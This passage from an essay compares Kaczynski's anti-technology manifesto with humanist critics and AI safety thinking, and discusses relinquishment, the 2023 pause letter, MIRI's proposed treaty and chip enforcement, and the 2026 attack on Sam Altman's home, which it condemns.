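Pessimists Archive also pointed out that more people had jobs in 2023 than ever before. That partly reflects population growth, and it is weak evidence against FC's argument, which was about machines that do everything better than people. The point about regulation is more serious, since strict rules could leave only a few large companies able to build AI. But anyone who opposes strict rules for that reason accepts one of Kaczynski's points, that control by an elite is a real concern.

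AI safety grew out of the fear that machines would seize power, and the comparison fails there because FC's argument did not depend on that happening. Kaczynski and the safety researchers also disagree about what success would mean. Safety researchers who achieved all their goals could help create the comfortable, well-run society of paragraph 174, which Kaczynski considered reason enough for a revolution.

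Russell, writing on enfeeblement, and Kulveit and colleagues, writing on lost influence, come closest to Kaczynski because they expect people to lose something even when AI works as intended. But they treat this as a problem that people might solve, while Kaczynski thought such losses showed that industrial society was beyond repair.

The table compares typical positions, and individual writers depart from them.

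| | Kaczynski | Humanist critics | Much AI safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm | People lose the power process, and their dignity with it | People lose skill, judgement, close relationships or their special standing | People die out or lose control of the future |
| The cause | Industrial technology, even when it works | A habit of valuing efficiency and performance above everything else | AI with the wrong goals, and competition to build it |
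| The standard of a good life | Effort toward real goals, alone or in a small group | Shared practices, friendship, faith and the search for truth | Whatever people would want on reflection, including some challenge |
| Whether advanced AI could succeed | No | Mostly as a limited tool that serves people | Yes, if people can align and control it |

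## Refusal, revolution, relinquishment and treaties

Critics who blame people's habits can start by changing their own, but those who blame the whole industrial system will accept only its end. Most AI safety proposals fall between these positions because they would stop one technology and leave the rest alone.

### Refusing alone and refusing together

Postman ended *Technopoly* with advice to individuals and a proposal for schools, though he did not expect either to stop technopoly. He urged readers to become "loving resistance fighters", who ignore an opinion poll until they know what the pollsters asked and why, and who refuse to treat efficiency as the main aim of human relationships. He wanted schools to teach the history of every subject, so that pupils would see how people came to believe what they now take for granted.

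The advice fits his diagnosis. If the harm lies in deferring to numbers and machines, a person who stops deferring escapes much of it, even if others don't stop. But refusing a technology doesn't undo the effects of other people's use of it. Someone who refuses to buy a car may still live in a town where nobody can reach the shops on foot, and a translator who never uses AI can still lose clients to it.

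In her 1990 manifesto, Glendinning argued that a purely personal view of technology is dangerously limited, because people who say they couldn't live without their word processor leave out what computers do to everyone else. She wanted society to dismantle nuclear, chemical, electromagnetic and computer technologies, along with genetic engineering and television, and replace them with technologies that communities could run themselves, such as solar and wind power. The list is hard to defend as it stands, because solar panels come from chemical plants and factories full of computers.

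Sale hoped that resistance would force a public debate about whether industrial society could last. He expected industrial society to collapse within a few decades anyway, and in 1995 he bet Kevin Kelly, the executive editor of *Wired*, $1,000 that it would do so by 2020, specifying economic ruin, revolt by the poor and environmental disaster. The book editor they had chosen as judge ruled narrowly for Kelly, but Sale did not accept the verdict.

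The Amish, a Christian group in North America, have refused some technologies for generations. Members of each local church agree on what to allow. Many districts permit a telephone in a shared shed but not in the house, where it might replace visits. There are now about 400,000 Amish, and their number doubles roughly every twenty years. They have a lot of collective autonomy, but their children usually leave school at about 14, and many communities shun adults who leave the church after baptism. They can also rely on other people's hospitals and on an army they do not serve in, while a country that refused a militarily useful technology would have no such protection.

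At the end of *Autonomous Technology*, Winner made the more modest suggestion that people sometimes disconnect a technology on purpose to find out what has come to depend on it, and then decide whether they want it back. This suits the worry about dependence particularly well, because a hospital that worked without its AI systems one day a month would learn which skills its staff were losing while there was still time to restore them.

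### Why "cannot be reformed" does not mean "must be destroyed"

Kaczynski, writing as FC, argued that measures like these could not work because no reform could reconcile freedom with industrial technology. He believed that people would lose their freedom for good if the industrial system survived. He also expected a later breakdown to do more harm than an early one, so he called for a revolution to bring the system down soon.

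In paragraph 167, FC acknowledged that a sudden breakdown would kill many people, because the world could no longer feed itself without advanced technology. The deaths could number in the billions, because so many people depend on synthetic fertiliser.

Even if nobody could reform the industrial system, that alone would not justify destroying it. Kaczynski also had to show that living with the system would be worse than its collapse.

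To do that, he needed a law of history that ruled out reform altogether. If reform is only difficult, even a small chance of success is worth a great deal when the alternative is billions of deaths. His five principles do not establish such a law, because he interpreted the first in a way that no evidence could refute.

He also had to rank freedom above life. In paragraph 168, FC wrote that many people value freedom and dignity more than a long life, and that it may be better to die fighting than to live long without purpose. People have often risked their own lives for freedom, but a revolution against industry would make that choice for everyone else, including infants and people who need insulin. Those it killed would have no freedom or purpose either. Moen's objection that Kaczynski never defended his values matters most here, because so many lives depend on them.

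Kaczynski's later book, *Anti-Tech Revolution*, avoids ranking freedom against lives. If competition between technological powers will leave the planet dead, an early collapse would save both. But this argument requires a confident forecast of industrial society's future, and he began the same book by arguing that nobody can predict a society's long-term development.

His third principle, that nobody can foresee the results of a very large change, raises the same problem for the manifesto, because the end of industry would be one of the largest changes in history. FC replied that revolutionaries need no plan for a new society, since they aim only to destroy the old one. This answers the objection from his fourth principle, about designing societies on paper, but the claim that survivors would be freer is still a prediction about the results of a very large change.

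FC's evidence was the fall of Rome. Simple tools survived it, but people let the aqueducts decay because maintaining them took a large organisation. This shows that people can lose complex technology, but not that they become free as a result, since much of medieval Europe's population lived as serfs, whose lords could forbid them to leave. FC also considered the objection that industry might return after 500 or 1,000 years, but avoided answering it by saying that nobody can predict or control events so far ahead. Kaczynski didn't apply the same doubt to his promise of freedom.

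### How other critics judged Kaczynski

Ellul had rejected political killing long before Kaczynski began. In *Violence* (1969), he argued that people who start using violence cannot easily stop, and that it provokes more violence. He thought violence belonged to the realm of necessity, from which he wanted people to free themselves.

Sale guessed that *Fifth Estate*, an anti-technology paper from Detroit, had influenced the manifesto more than any other publication. One of the paper's writers replied at length under a pen name. Fulano (1996), in *The Unabomber And The Future Of Industrial Society*, compared the call for collapse to an International Monetary Fund consultant's advice that some people starve now so that their country's economy will do better later. He thought a campaign to destabilise society would drive frightened people closer to the state, and that only majorities could make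 the change he wanted. He also noted that Kaczynski's warning about unforeseeable consequences had come true for Kaczynski himself, whose image ended up on bumper stickers and sweatshirts.

Fulano nevertheless wrote that "we need neither condemn nor condone him" and asked for a pardon. He was right that people can oppose the death penalty for a murderer, but they can still condemn the murders.

At Kaczynski's trial, neither side took his ideas seriously as a motive. Prosecutors called them a cover for hatred, while his lawyers attributed the bombings to mental illness, and a defence psychiatrist provisionally diagnosed schizophrenia. Fleming accepts that Kaczynski suffered from depression and anxiety but finds little evidence of psychosis or delusions. He concludes that psychology may help explain why Kaczynski became violent, but only his ideology can explain why he wanted revenge on scientists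 and executives rather than people he knew. This makes it harder to dismiss the manifesto as a symptom of illness, though Kaczynski's sincerity doesn't show that its argument is sound.

### Violence over AI in 2026

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas, who pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and faces federal charges. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), prosecutors said he had written against AI companies, and his lawyer said in July that he had been in acute psychosis. The judge set a preliminary hearing for August.

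Some reports made the legal position sound more settled than it was. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* reported that the federal prosecutor was treating the attack as domestic terrorism. But NTD's *Man Charged After Molotov Cocktail Attack on OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's Home* quotes the prosecutor as saying he would do so "if the evidence shows" that the man meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

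Two days after the attack, shots hit Altman's home. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*, reports that the authorities blamed hatred of AI for the first attack, but does not say the same of the second. Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures* (2026) reports that someone also fired that spring at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre.

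In GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), Jordyn Abrams calls Kaczynski the forefather of modern anti-technology extremism. She distinguishes people who aim only to destroy AI or industry from extremists who add hostility to technology to an older cause. The researcher Mauro Lubrano has found such hostility among some violent anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists. Abrams also cites a 2026 study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. This does not show that the fear causes the support, and few people who endorse violence in a survey ever commit any. Abrams describes many of the public's grievances about technology as legitimate.

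Experts interviewed by Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, blame the extremism partly on how the industry talks about AI. People who hear that AI will disrupt their lives and that nobody can stop it may become desperate. If so, executives who call AI unstoppable are spreading the claim that made Kaczynski give up on reform.

AI safety groups condemned the attack at once. The head of the Future of Life Institute called it "despicable and utterly indefensible". PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned all violence, intimidation and harassment, and said everyone deserves to be safe, including Altman. The suspect had joined PauseAI's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, one of which was ambiguous and drew a warning from moderators. He held no role in the group and attended no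 events. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Stop AI, a separate group, also condemned the violence and said he had never been a member.

Some commentators used the attack to argue that the whole movement was dangerous. Yudkowsky answered in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that a belief does not become false because somebody could use it to justify violence. He is right, though people who warn of extinction still have to be careful about how desperate listeners may interpret them. PauseAI replied that organised, peaceful movements give frightened people something lawful to do, and that without them isolated individuals would act with nobody urging restraint.

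Yudkowsky also argued that violence against people in the industry could not work. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to close it, its owners would replace him, and if one company failed, others would buy the chips it had wanted. Stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people at risk, he argued, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, a forum essay, adds that violence would replace a contest of ideas with one of force, which safety advocates would quickly lose. These are good arguments for anyone tempted to think that a large enough danger justifies anything. But the attack would have been wrong even if it had worked, and PauseAI's simpler reason, that everyone deserves to be safe, applies even then.

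### Joy's relinquishment and Kurzweil's reply

Joy wanted people to agree to give up certain technologies. He used *relinquishment* to mean limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He had first considered defences, such as the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal for a kind of immune system for the planet, made of tiny machines that would destroy harmful ones, but he feared it might attack living things by mistake.

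Joy's best precedent was the abandonment of biological weapons. The United States gave them up without waiting for other countries, because they were hard to create but would be easy for terrorists to copy. International treaties banned biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. Joy accepted that checking compliance would be much harder for technologies with so many commercial uses. Inspectors would need access on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets, and scientists would have to report colleagues who broke the rules.

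The history of these treaties suggests that inspection matters more than signatures. The 1972 biological weapons treaty created no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. The chemical weapons treaty does have inspectors, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, although Syria used chemical weapons after joining.

Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that anyone could choose which technologies to give up. In a reply excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he pointed out that people still cannot say whether cars have been good for society on balance, yet Joy wanted such judgements made in advance. But people rarely need to settle whether a technology is good overall. Governments took lead out of petrol, for example, without first deciding whether cars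 were good for society.

Kurzweil agreed with Joy about the dangers and had helped alert him to them, but in *Promise and Peril* (2000) he objected to giving up whole fields. He argued that this would mean telling millions of people with cancer that researchers had cancelled the search for new treatments because someone might misuse them. It would also ruin any company or country that did it alone. Nobody could cancel nanotechnology as a single project, because engineers in every industry were making things smaller. A broad ban would drive the work underground, leaving the knowledge to the least responsible people. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he added that only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop such technologies altogether.

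He again quoted Kaczynski before naming him, this time on why nobody can keep modern medicine and discard the rest of technology. He agreed that the benefits and risks were deeply entangled, but thought the benefits were greater. He favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment, which forbids particular dangerous designs and so would fail if every part of technology really did depend on every other part. Under it, engineers would agree not to build machines that could copy themselves in the wild. Any self-copying machine they did build would have to fetch its instructions from a secure central computer, so that its owners could stop it spreading.

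Kurzweil's narrow limits would also need regulators and computer-assisted surveillance, so they would lessen the loss of privacy but not prevent it. He and Joy disagree mostly about how much technology to give up, a disagreement that recurs throughout the debate about AI.

### From a six-month pause to a treaty

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. The letter said that it was not asking for a pause on AI development in general. It also raised one of the older critics' concerns, asking, "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" No leading laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own AI company four months later.

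The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) replaced the fixed period with conditions. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement on safety and strong public support. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* later adopted the same two conditions. The statement listed economic obsolescence, disempowerment and the loss of freedom and dignity among its reasons, as well as extinction.

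Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), went further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). The Decoder quotes their claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They wanted a worldwide ban and suggested making it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, thought the book left too much unsettled to justify such confidence. But people who put the danger at 10% might also want a treaty, just as passengers would refuse to board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing.

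*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* describes MIRI's draft treaty as requiring countries to gather the specialised chips that train and run large AI systems into a limited number of data centres, and to allow their use only under international supervision. If a country secretly built its own data centre and diplomacy failed, the others would destroy it with conventional weapons. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this is force, but argues that it differs from private violence because everyone would know the rules in advance and could avoid it by obeying them, much as people avoid prison by paying their taxes.

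That is a real difference, but a taxpayer in a democracy can vote on the tax, while a country that never signed could still face an attack. Yudkowsky would accept the risk even with North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. People who think superintelligence is less dangerous than he does will find that harder to accept. He cites as a precedent the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, on which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated despite their hostility. It has worked better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do.

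A treaty on AI would be easier to enforce than Joy would have predicted, because building the most capable AI systems has required more than knowledge. It has also taken enormous buildings, a great deal of electricity and chips that only a few factories can make, and inspectors could examine these.

This advantage may not last. Suppose training a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips today, and better methods halve that number every year. It would take 3,125 chips after five years, about 98 after ten and only six after fourteen. Inspectors can find a warehouse full of chips, but to find six they would have to search people's homes, and Kurzweil's warning about tyranny would begin to apply. If the number halved every three years instead, it would take 42 years to reach six. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why Yudkowsky and Soares also wanted to outlaw the publication of research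 on more powerful AI methods. Such a ban comes close to what Joy meant by limiting the pursuit of knowledge, and scientists would lose some of their freedom.

By early December 2026 no such treaty was in force. Governments had issued declarations at a series of AI summits, and in 2025 the United Nations had created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI, but neither can stop a company from training a model. In May, MIRI (2026) wrote of widespread calls for an international ban, but governments were still a long way from signing one. Yudkowsky reported some progress inside the United States. He told people proposing a national halt to new data centres, who had asked his opinion, that a superintelligence built abroad would be just as deadly. They later added to their proposal a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules.

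Even the strictest of these proposals would leave people with their hospitals, cars, power stations and ordinary software. Kaczynski believed that the parts of technology couldn't be separated in this way, but a country can stop training larger AI models without giving up antibiotics. It might lose cures that a superintelligence would have found, or wait longer for them, which is Kurzweil's objection on a smaller scale. The loss would be temporary if researchers learned to build such a system safely. The ban in the October 2025 statement would end at that point if the public agreed, while Stop AI wants a permanent ban.

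The requirement for public support allows the older critics' objections to affect the decision, which a purely technical test of safety would not. Voters could believe that a superintelligence was under control and still refuse it because they wanted to keep doing the work themselves.
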